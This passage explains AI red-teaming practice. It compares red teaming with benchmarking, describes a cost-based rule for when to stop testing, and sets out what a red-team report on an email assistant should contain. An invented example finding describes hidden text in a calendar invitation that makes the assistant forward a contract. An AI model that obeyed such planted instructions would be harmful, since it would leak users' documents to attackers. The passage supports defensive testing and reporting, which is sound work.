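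Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism about red teaming and answer part of it in their account of Microsoft's work. They distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, in which testers give several models the same fixed set of tests and compare the scores. A benchmark can only measure harms that its designers anticipated. Red teaming takes much more human effort, but it can discover new kinds of harm and failures that depend on how people use a particular product.

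A benchmark for the email assistant might be 1,000 hostile emails that the company sends to every new version. The red team would look for something the benchmark lacks, such as a hostile calendar invitation, and the company could then add invitations to the benchmark. At Microsoft, other teams run the standard safety benchmarks so that the red team can concentrate on exploring. On this view, teams shouldn't expect red teaming to produce a safety score, and an exercise with an open-ended goal isn't necessarily badly designed.

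Bullwinkel and colleagues also argue that red teaming can be worthwhile even though it will never prove a system safe. They cite research showing that if a language model has any chance of producing a certain output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training can therefore make jailbreaks harder but can't rule them out. The practical aim is to repeat the cycle of attack and repair until a successful attack costs more than it is worth. They hope that prompt injection will become like buffer overflows, a memory flaw that troubled software in the early 2000s and that engineers have largely contained without eliminating.

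This gives a team a sensible but rough rule for when to stop. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant can refund $50, and the cheapest attack that skilled testers can find would cost a fraudster $200. More testing for refund fraud would probably waste money, at least until somebody publishes a cheaper method. But $200 would be a very low price for the addresses of all the shop's customers, so the team should keep testing for ways to steal them.

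The argument doesn't resolve the complaint about poor reporting, because outsiders can't tell whether attacks now take more time and money unless the team publishes how much it needed before and after the repairs. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it an open question how far red teams should standardise their practices so that they can communicate their methods and findings clearly.

### What a useful report contains

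Feffer and colleagues want a report to state, at a minimum, what resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations the product has had. They also suggest that a team decide how much risk is acceptable before it starts, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. The table shows what a short report on the email assistant might contain, with invented details.

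| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The version of 3 March, with its normal instructions and filters, and with forwarding switched on |
| Access | Ordinary user accounts and a copy of the developer's instructions, but no source code |
| Actors | A scammer who can send emails and invitations, and a user in distress |
| Effort | Four testers for ten working days, plus 6,000 automated attempts, at a total cost of $30,000 |
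| Findings | Hidden text in an invitation made the assistant forward a contract in 9 of 150 trials. Severity: high. The first success took six hours |
| Fixes | The developer switched off forwarding to outside addresses. Two testers who knew about the change spent three days trying to get around it and failed |
| Untested areas | Languages other than English, dishonest employees and the phone app |

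The team can publish all of this without including the hostile invitation. Feffer and colleagues note that the cost is particularly safe to reveal, and knowing it would help other organisations decide whether they could afford a similar test.

The last row may be the one a customer most needs, though companies have the least reason to volunteer it. For example, a clinic in Lisbon would learn from it that nobody had tested the assistant in Portuguese. The clinic could then pay for its own test, or keep the assistant away from patients' emails until someone had done one.
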